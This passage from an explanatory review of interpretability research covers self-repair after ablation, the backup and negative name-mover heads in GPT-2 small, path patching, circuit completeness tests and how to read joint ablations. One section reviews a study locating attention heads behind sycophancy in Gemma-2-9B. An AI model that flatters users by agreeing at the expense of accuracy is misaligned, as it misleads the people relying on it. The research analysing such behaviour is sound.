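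Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might cancel those that don't fit. They did not test this hypothesis directly or measure how much the reversals reduce ablation scores. The reversals do show, however, that much of what a layer writes may never reach the output. A head's direct effect ignores later reversals, so it can overstate the head's contribution even in an intact model.

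### How repair changes with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into its sources on the indirect object task. They ablated heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit, and measured the logit difference between the two names. Their accounting is

H = D − R − B − N,

where D is the direct contribution removed and H is the fall in the logit difference. R comes from weaker opposition by heads that suppress the name the model is about to output, B from all other heads and MLP layers, and N from rescaling.

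Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found an even smaller role for rescaling, at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Both figures are well below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, probably in part because both later studies measured differences between answers, which rescaling affects less than it affects a single logit.

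Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. For each model, they estimated how much later layers repair the logit difference when ablation removes 0.5 logits of direct contribution. At 410 million parameters, repair was about 0.55 logits, so the logit difference ended slightly higher than before. At 12 billion, repair was only about 0.12 logits, and the logit difference fell by 0.38. The same contribution would therefore have an ablation score near zero in the small model but a substantial one in the large model. The smaller models had more suppression that ablation could remove, which accounts for part of the difference. These results come from one task with templated sentences, so the trend may not hold elsewhere.

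### Why self-repair exists

Nobody ablates components during ordinary training or use, so it is unclear why a model would tolerate their loss. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that sets random parts of a network to zero so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. But McGrath and colleagues found a form of self-repair, the Hydra effect, in a model trained without dropout. This shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may strengthen it.

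McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that there is a "natural dropout", in which training updates might occasionally break a component and so favour networks that can do without it. No one has shown that this happens. Networks can tolerate damage without being trained on it. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that small transformers trained only on clean number sequences could often continue corrupted ones, though they treat recovery from bad input as a separate problem.

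The results on adjacent layers make the role of dropout harder to judge. Patrawala and colleagues found no reversals in GPT-2 and Phi, and they tentatively suggest that the dropout steps in those models discourage them. But two model families are too few to separate the effect of dropout from other differences in design and training. GPT-2 models also show self-repair under ablation, so reversal between adjacent layers can't be the only source of self-repair.

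Rushing and Nanda think iterative inference may explain part of self-repair. On this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running prediction of the next token, and many layers each reduce its error. If a head that normally does some job is missing, the signal that the job is needed stays in the stream, and a later head can act on that signal. As evidence, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose direct effect shrinks when its own output is added to its input, as if the job were already done. The backup heads from the indirect object task also copy names in ordinary text, so they don't act only when another head has been removed.

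There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, although Rushing and Nanda report this only as an informal observation. Circuits with several interdependent steps are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a later head may not be able to replace an early step in time.

Gupta and colleagues propose a more specific account, in which late suppression corrects an earlier overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit difference rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. If this account is right, ablating the heads that cause the overshoot leaves less to correct. Suppression and overshoot broadly developed together during training, but the team did not intervene on either, so the link could have another cause.

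Self-repair probably has several causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the only cause is standing opposition between components, and their evidence is good on the tasks they studied. But the arithmetic of LayerNorm and softmax produces some repair even if no component has learned to oppose another. Rushing and Nanda warn that other cases may also be side effects of putting a model into states it never reaches in normal use.

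### How the type of ablation changes the answer

The replacement value affects how much an ablation removes and how much repair follows. Rushing and Nanda counted how often ablating one head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows rescaling clearly, lowered the LayerNorm scale on the head's top 2% of tokens. The scale fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head in the last layer could raise the correct logit even when the head had been supporting it. For some heads, however, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

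Ahmad and colleagues show that an ablation may not remove a signal at all. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's value on a statement and its value on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and let Δ be the second value minus the first. Replacing the neuron's output with v puts it at

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. On the true statement, m = 2 and Δ = −2. The three ablations then have very different effects:

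| Replacement | Value | λ | Effect on the true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two statements | 2 | 0 | Removes the true/false signal |
| Resample from a similar true statement | 3 | +1 | Changes nothing |
| Resample from a similar false statement | 1 | −1 | Reverses the signal |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | Pushes past the value for "false" |

On the false statement, zero ablation gives λ = +2, which strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. If a later neuron has γ = −0.2, its apparent repair on the true statement is 0.2 under mean ablation and either 0 or 0.4 under resample ablation. The straight-line rule holds only for λ between −1 and +1, so it can't give a reliable figure for zero ablation.

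Mean ablation isn't always neutral either. When a neuron's values on two matching statements are nearly equal, even a small distance from their midpoint gives a large λ. Ahmad and colleagues found λ as high as 5.1. Averaging over many resample ablations mixes replacements that leave the signal intact with ones that reverse it. Researchers who report a small ablation effect should therefore state which replacement they used and, for resampling, whether the replacement prompts called for the same answer.

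### What a small ablation effect shows

A small drop after ablation shows that, on those inputs and with that replacement, the model can produce nearly the same output without the component's normal contribution. This is evidence against the claim that the model depends on that component alone. But the component may still contribute a lot in the intact model, so an ablation ranking can put the wrong component first. Suppose head A has a direct effect of 0.6, and self-repair makes up for 0.45 of it when A is removed. Head B has a direct effect of 0.4, and self-repair makes up for 0.1. Their ablation scores are 0.15 and 0.30, so B ranks first even though A adds more to the answer.

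Rushing and Nanda are not too worried about this for circuit discovery as a whole. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and because repair is partial, their scores tend to stay high enough to include them in the circuit. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded. Choosing only the top component is more fragile than choosing a set, since a moderate difference in repair can change which of two strong components ranks first.

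Comparing a component's ablation score with its direct effect can reveal hidden repair. If the direct effect is much larger, the researcher can repeat the ablation with the LayerNorm scale fixed to measure how much of the gap comes from rescaling. Holding later components at their original outputs then shows how much of the loss their responses were offsetting. When Gupta and colleagues held selected backup heads in Pythia-12B at their original outputs, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.58 to 0.88. The net change in the remaining heads' direct effects had been only 0.07, apparently because helpful and harmful responses partly cancelled out. Heads can therefore matter once another component is missing, even when the net response is small.

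A component with a small direct effect and a small ablation score may be unimportant, or it may pass on information that other components can also supply. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for those other components by removing a chosen set, rescoring the rest, and picking out those whose ablation effects have grown.

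## Path patching and the backup heads of GPT-2 small

The best-documented backup heads belong to the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Eight of these are backup heads, which they found only by removing the three heads that contribute most and searching again. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

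### Path patching to the logits

Ablation also captures how later heads respond to the loss. To exclude those responses, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen paths. The method needs an original sentence from the task and a new sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, so that it has no single right answer. To measure how a sender head h affects a set of receivers, a researcher takes these steps:

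1. Run the model on both sentences and store every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving h its output from the new sentence and holding every other head at its output from the original. The MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute as usual.
3. During this run, record what each receiver would compute from its altered input.
4. Run the original sentence once more, insert the recorded values at the receivers, and let everything after them recompute.
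5. Compare the logit difference in this last run with the model's normal one, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Because step 2 holds the other heads fixed, the change in h reaches the receivers only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as the receiver. The result is close to the direct effect of h, but it also includes effects that pass through the MLP layers.

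Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching heads 9.9, 9.6 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads push towards the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so they push against the right name.

Wang and colleagues found that the first three of the five heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and that the more these heads attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To test whether they copy names in general, the team calculated what each would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three heads name movers. The other two lower the logits of the names they attend to, so the team called them negative name movers.

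*MURANO* (2026), which presents software for reproducing interpretability experiments, patched each head's output at the last token and found the same five heads at the extremes.

### Working back from the name movers

Copying explains how "Mary" reaches the output, but not why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, then uses the weights to mix the value vectors from those positions. Wang and colleagues repeated path patching with the name movers' queries as the receivers. In step 3 they recorded the query each name mover would compute after the change to h, and in step 4 they inserted that query and ran the rest of the model.

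Four heads lowered the logit difference when patched along this route: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

These heads carry two signals, one about where the first "John" is and one about which name it is. The team altered the signals separately by patching in the heads' outputs from other sentences. Let P be +1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. Let T be +1 for the original name signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for a signal that swaps the two names. The results approximately follow

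logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T.

With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model then favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary". No one had altered the name movers' own weights or outputs; they copied the wrong name because earlier heads had directed them to it.

A third round, with the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers, found four heads at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John", and the other two, which are induction heads, attend to the token after it. Induction heads normally predict how a repeated sequence continues, but in this task their output seems to indicate that a name is a repeat and where it first occurred. Further rounds found the heads that supply input to the induction heads, along with three weaker heads.

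| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repeat using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
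| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10; 9.7, 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9 | Support "Mary" mainly when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is weaker for some of these links than for others. Wang and colleagues say they left out several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. *MURANO* tested the S-inhibition heads' effect on each name mover's query, and the account held for only two of the three name movers. Patching lowered the logit difference for 9.9 and 10.0, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts, but raised it by 4.9% for 9.6.

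### What the top head alone would suggest

A researcher who ranked heads by direct contribution and looked only at the top one would probably report that GPT-2 small finds the indirect object with head 9.9, which attends to the right name and copies it. That description of 9.9 is correct, but it omits the other heads involved in the task. Earlier heads determine which name 9.9 attends to, two other heads do the same copying, and two more work against it.

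The earlier heads also helped Wang and colleagues predict when the model would fail. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it, which knowing only that head 9.9 copies names wouldn't have suggested. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary was tired" between the two clauses, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time.

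The top-head account also implies that the model should do badly without 9.9. A tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, tests this on eight prompts. Its code selects the head with the largest direct contribution, using an argmax, and sets that head's output at the last token to zero. The head is 9.9, which directly contributes 2.99 of the logit difference of 3.55. If nothing else changed, about 0.57 would remain. In fact 2.92 remained, so other components made up for almost four fifths of the loss. (The tutorial's text gives the result as 2.99, but the code's output is 2.92.)

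Most of the compensation came from two heads. Head 10.7 pushed less against the right name, which added about 1 to the logit difference, and head 10.10 pushed more toward it, which added about 0.8. The LayerNorm scale changed by about 4%, which adds only about 0.02 to the remaining 0.57, so rescaling explains almost none of the recovery.

The top-scoring head can also differ between similar models. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found largely the same circuit in GPT-2 medium as in GPT-2 small. But the head with the largest effect in GPT-2 medium was 19.1, a negative head that attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit. Someone who looked only at the top head would conclude that the small model copies the right name and the larger one suppresses the wrong name, even though both models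 do both.

### Removing all three name movers

Most classes in the circuit have several members, so Wang and colleagues wanted to check that they had not missed any name movers. They mean-ablated all three name movers they had found at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Later studies also found a small effect. In *MURANO* the logit difference rose from 3.484 to 3.520. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* it fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. *ObserverBench* (2026) and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) mean-ablated whole groups of heads and also reproduced the backup behaviour. The 18% drop in the TransformerLens tutorial is larger than the 5% drop, although the tutorial removed only one head. The tutorial also used zero ablation and only eight prompts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

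Wang and colleagues ran path patching to the logits again with the name movers still ablated. Heads that had previously made a slight positive contribution now contributed the most. Some were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. Of the rest, the team kept the eight with effects above 2% and called them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary and report that the exact selection has little effect on the circuit's behavior.

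The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and favours that name, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. All eight count as "backups" because of what they contribute after the ablation, and the last four would be hard to recognise from their normal behaviour.

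The backup heads are also active in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the eight together directly contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards. Holding them at their original outputs after the removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that their response supports the behaviour. Their response also grew as one, two and then three name movers were removed. This fits the standing, proportional responses described by Ahmad and colleagues better than it fits a switch that turns on only when every name mover is gone.

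The model's MLP layers gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues left these layers out of the circuit but tested the effect of removing them. Removing the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, while removing any one of the other eleven did little harm. Removing all eleven together took the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLP layers would therefore look irrelevant if scored one at a time, but the model can't do the task with all eleven removed. The experiment doesn't show whether they compensate for one another or whether many small losses add up.

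The top-ranked layer might not be specific to the task either. The TransformerLens tutorial suggests that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small works as an extension of the token encoding. If so, later layers depend on its output for almost everything the model does.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Copy Suppression* why the negative heads weaken when the name movers disappear. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text as well as on this task. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

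They tested how much of the head's behavior this explains by removing everything else the head does. At each position, the head could act only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower those tokens' logits. This restricted version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Without that prediction, the negative heads have much less to suppress. To confirm this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal from the name movers to the negative heads with one from a sentence with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference in attention weight of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

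The team also calculated each later head's share of the self-repair. If x_c is head c's direct contribution to the logit difference before the name movers are ablated and y_c is its contribution afterwards, the share is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i),

where the sum covers all the later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. A head can have a large share without ever favouring the right name, since a change from −1.5 to −0.5 adds as much as a change from 0 to 1. *Mechanistic Tomography* also points to the negative heads. Among its three groups of name movers, backups and negative heads, the interaction between the name movers and the negative heads ranked first.

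Backup heads attend to "Mary" less when the name movers predict it. When that prediction is missing, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it.

How the backup heads detect the loss is less clear. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", most backup heads hardly changed. The backups must therefore use information in the rest of that output, but the team could not identify it. The same test showed that the negative heads also rely partly on this information.

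Negative heads can also compensate for each other. If a researcher ablates 10.7, the token it would have suppressed remains strongly predicted, and 11.10 suppresses it instead. Ablating 10.7 alone therefore understates how much it normally suppresses the correct name.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three tests to judge the whole circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit C work normally and all the other heads are mean-ablated, and let M be the full model. The circuit is faithful if

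|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, each of which is enough for the task. Either one alone would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model respond alike to further removals. For every subset K of the circuit,

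|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small, where "∖ K" means "with the heads in K removed". The value is called the incompleteness score. If C is C₁ and K removes all of it, the circuit can do nothing, but the model still has C₂, so the score is large.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, which had the name movers but no backups or negative heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Leaving out the backups makes little difference while the name movers are present, and leaving out the negative heads removes their opposition, which can offset losses elsewhere. In the 26-head circuit, removing both negative heads raised the logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07. The 87% figure implies a starting value of 3.10, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The naive circuit's problem shows up in the completeness test,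 where it does badly without the name movers while the full model still succeeds.

Testing every subset is impractical, because 26 heads have about 67 million of them. When the team removed random subsets or whole classes, the 26-head circuit had low incompleteness scores. They then ran a greedy search, which builds K one head at a time and tries to maximize the mismatch. It found sets with scores of up to 3.09, close to the model's entire logit difference of 3.56. One set contained 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, a mixture of classes that the team could not interpret. The greedy search found similarly high scores for the naive circuit, so the extra heads brought no clear improvement on this hardest test.

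The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads for which

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

is large. Removing K first matters because v may have no visible effect while another head covers for it. In the example with two circuits, a head in C₁ shows its importance only after K has removed C₂. Every head passed, if "large" means at least 1% of the original logit difference. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely did, each changing the logit difference by 0.04.

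The results for the name movers and backups show how much depends on what has already gone. Wang and colleagues removed these heads from the circuit one after another:

| Heads removed so far | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | 2.26 |
| 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 |
| All three name movers | 2.11 |
| Name movers and six backups | 0.81 |

Removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the logit difference. The formula takes absolute values, so this rise counts as evidence that the circuit needs 9.6. The six backups account for a fall of 1.30, compared with 0.51 for the three name movers. This difference doesn't make the backups more important in the intact model, and the figures would probably differ if the backups had been removed first.

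### Removing the class and searching again

The first round of path patching ranked the backup heads low, which was correct for the intact model. Wang and colleagues had to remove all the name movers together to find them. Removing only head 9.9 would have been a weaker test, because 9.6 and 10.0 would still have been copying "Mary". A researcher should therefore group the top heads by what they do, remove the whole group, and score the remaining heads again.

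The second ranking is most useful when compared with the first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores each head h by

growth(h) = effect of ablating h after the group is removed − effect of ablating h in the intact model.

The test measured how often a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would give 50%. The best score from the intact model reached 66.5%. Scoring heads only after removing the name movers gave about 76%, and the result was no higher because heads that had mattered all along still ranked high. Ranking heads by how much their scores grew after the removal gave 94.1%. The change in each head's direct contribution gave 97.1%, but Wang and colleagues had used a similar measure to choose the backups, so some of that agreement was guaranteed.

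Heads might also change in response to any large disruption, so the study removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to cause similar damage at similar depths. The known backups then ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, compared with 94.1% when the original three heads were removed. Holding the LayerNorm scale fixed raised the 94.1% to 98.3%, so rescaling didn't produce the result.

A second search may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues stopped after two rounds and the greedy search still found large gaps in their circuit. Their list of eight backup heads is also not the only reasonable one. The eight heads with the highest growth scores completed the circuit about as well. When the name movers were removed, the mismatch between the circuit's response and the model's was 0.24 with the high-growth heads and 0.30 with the published backups, a difference not much larger than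 the uncertainty.

A researcher can repeat the cycle until removing all the heads found so far destroys the behaviour and another search finds no new backups. Removing many heads can damage the model in general, so the researcher also needs to make the usual comparison with removing random sets of heads from the same layers.

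## Removing components in groups: what single removals cannot show

Researchers found the backup heads in GPT-2 small only by removing all three name movers together. To interpret a joint removal, researchers compare the resulting drop in performance with the sum of the drops from removing each component alone. The joint drop can be larger or smaller than that sum, and researchers disagree about which result to call redundancy.

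### Two components and three ways to combine them

Suppose two components, A and B, produce the whole of a logit difference of 4. Let a be 1 when A works normally and 0 when a researcher has removed it, and define b in the same way for B. The components might combine in any of these ways:

- OR: output = 4 × min(1, a + b). Either component is enough without the other.
- AND: output = 4 × max(0, a + b − 1). The output needs both components.
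- Sum: output = 2a + 2b. Each component adds 2, whatever the other does.

| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one component | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Loss from removing both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain from restoring one alone in a corrupted run | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Interaction | +4 | −4 | 0 |

Removing both components lowers the output by 4 in every case. The drops from removing each component alone add up to 0 in the OR case, as if neither component mattered, and to 8 in the AND case, twice the drop from removing both. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. An AND gate can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one.

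Write L(A) and L(B) for the single losses and L(A, B) for the joint loss. The interaction in the last row is

I = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B).

Grouping the terms differently makes it easier to interpret:

I = [L(A, B) − L(B)] − L(A).

The bracketed term is the drop in performance from removing A when B is already missing, so the interaction is how much more A matters without B than with it. The growth score in *Conditional Co-Ablation* is the same quantity, with a whole group of heads in place of B.

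In this small model, the bracket also equals the gain from restoring A in a run where both components are missing. A component that scores high when restored alone but low when removed alone may therefore have a substitute. The two quantities match less closely in a real model, because a corrupted prompt changes many other components too.

Real backup components usually make up only part of the loss. Suppose A supplies the full 4, and B contributes nothing until A is removed, when it supplies 2.8. Removing A lowers the total by 1.2, removing B doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 4. The interaction is 2.8, the amount that B restores when A is removed.

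But a positive interaction doesn't prove that one component backs up the other. In the earlier example of erasure, head P adds 1 and neuron N subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing P lowers the output by 0.3, removing N raises it by 0.7 (a loss of −0.7), and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = +0.7, although N counteracts P and could never replace it. We can tell the difference from the single removals, because removing a component that counteracts another improves the output.

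GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups have a clearly positive interaction. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the losses from removing each of these eleven heads singly added up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together gave a loss of 1.30. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum of the single losses. It was also close for the three name movers alone, whose single losses added up to 0.30 and whose joint loss was 0.28, even though other heads were compensating for all three. A group can therefore look additive when the heads that compensate for it are outside the group.

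Testing pairs can also miss redundancy. If any one of three components can produce the output, removing any two leaves the output unchanged, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The redundancy appears only when a researcher removes all three.

### Two meanings of "redundancy"

A single top scorer is misleading when another component could perform the same function. Removing both components then reduces performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Several papers use "redundancy" for the opposite result, in which removing both reduces performance by less than that sum.

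*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ablated selected attention heads and parts of the MLP layers, separately and then together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.81 (about 24%) smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper interprets this shortfall as redundancy but notes that it comes from a single measurement. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* tested all 15 pairs of six heads and likewise called the pair with the largest shortfall "the most strongly redundant".

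This usage would be correct if the researchers were adding components. In the OR case, restoring either component alone gains 4, but restoring both gains only 4, less than the sum of 8. Removing components reverses the sign of this difference. If the joint loss is less than the sum of the separate losses, removing A has already done some of the damage that removing B would do. This happens when both components lie on one path, for example when B only processes what A supplies. It also happens when the measure has a floor, such as accuracy that can't fall much below chance.

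A shared path doesn't fully explain the jet result. The losses from removing each head alone totalled 2.244, so the larger was at least 1.122, yet removing both together caused a loss of only 0.732. At least one head therefore made the result worse once the other was missing, whereas a backup would have improved it. Perhaps the two outputs normally balance each other, and later layers work better with neither than with only one.

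### Do sycophancy heads back each other up?

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They prompted Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to play people who agree for different reasons. For the persona that agrees to preserve harmony, they zero-ablated heads one at a time and in pairs.

They measured each effect by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the ablation. It is zero if the ablation changes nothing and grows as the probabilities move further apart. They called a pair synergistic if ablating both components together had a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects, and redundant if it had a smaller one.

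| Heads | Total of single values | Joint value | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 | Synergistic |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

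Jain and colleagues' measurements don't support their description of heads 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 as "mutually substitutable backup heads". If either head in a pair could replace the other, removing both should do more damage than the single removals suggest. But removing both heads in each "redundant" pair changed the output less than removing one of them alone. For 22.10 and 22.11, for example, the effects of the single removals total 0.019, so the larger is at least 0.0095, but the effect of removing both is 0.004.

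KL divergence makes these ratios hard to interpret, because small values grow roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If an ablation shifts the logits by a small amount δ, the divergence is about ½ Var(δ), where the variance is taken over possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two ablations shift the logits by δ₁ and δ₂, and the joint ablation shifts them by exactly δ₁ + δ₂. There is then no interaction between the heads, and

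joint value / total of single values = 1 + 2 Cov(δ₁, δ₂) / [Var(δ₁) + Var(δ₂)].

This ratio is 2 if the two shifts are identical, 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they cancel exactly. All six reported ratios fall between 0 and 2, so heads that don't interact could have produced any of them. A ratio of 1.74 would then mean that two heads push the output in similar directions, and a ratio of 0.16 that they push it in nearly opposite directions. Noise may also have affected the ratios, since the effects are tiny. The single values for 22.9 and 22.3 total 0.018 here but 0.015 in the paper's separate list of single heads.

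Jain and colleagues also ablated their six highest-priority heads together. The joint effect was 0.006, while the individual effects summed to 0.032. The team attributes this gap to the heads compensating for one another, but none of the six can compensate when all of them are ablated. Opposing effects would explain the gap better. When ten heads were ablated, the joint effect rose to 0.070, close to the sum of 0.072, but this was still only 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer's output.

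A signed measure would be more informative. One example is the logit of a word that begins an agreeing reply minus the logit of a word that begins a correction. If 22.11 backs up 22.10, removing 22.10 should increase 22.11's effect on this difference.

### How a measure can create false substitutes

Counting only right and wrong answers can make independent components look like substitutes. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the logit difference, and the model answers correctly whenever the difference is above 1. Removing either one leaves a difference of 2 and a correct answer, while removing both leaves 0 and a wrong answer. Accuracy therefore follows the OR pattern even though the logit difference is a sum. This may explain part of a result in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which found that in 85.5% of the cases where a group of 21 heads flipped the answer, no single head could flip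 it.

Measures of prediction error have a related problem. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) replaced heads' attention weights with fixed averages in a small model with 144 heads, which freezes a head's attention pattern without removing the head. For one set of 36 heads, freezing a single head raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.033% on average. Those increases add up to about 1.2%, but freezing all 36 heads together raised perplexity by 4.1%. Some of these heads may compensate for one another, but small errors that push the predictions the same way can also raise the loss more than in proportion to their number, as they do for KL divergence.

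### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a demonstration of group removal in Qwen3-32B, a model that had answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

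Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a causal experiment with an appropriate control. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on all 18 neurons, or whether a different set would have had the same effect. In its public account, Goodfire doesn't explain how it chose the size of the group or what it replaced the neurons' outputs with.

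Yavuz investigated these questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Six neurons in each group had the largest measured effects. The other six were the next highest on a gradient estimate, so neurons that are weak on their own could also be included.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Zeroing all 12 neurons being tested lowered the margin (the right option's logit minus the wrong one's) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing subsets of the 12 changed the margin by almost exactly the sum of their members' individual effects, and no pair interacted noticeably. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on each of the original ten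 questions, and still did when the two options swapped places. A researcher looking for a single "capital city neuron" would probably have chosen it.

Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' outputs with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer. There was no sign that they carried information about Paris or any other answer. A comparison with random neurons couldn't have revealed this, because it tests only whether the chosen neurons matter more than others.

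The second experiment used two-step questions like the Lion King riddle. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each of three models, kept the ones it could answer: 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz then set the 12 neurons to the values they had on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?".

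This patch made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of the 32 cases. Random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the full group flipped the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
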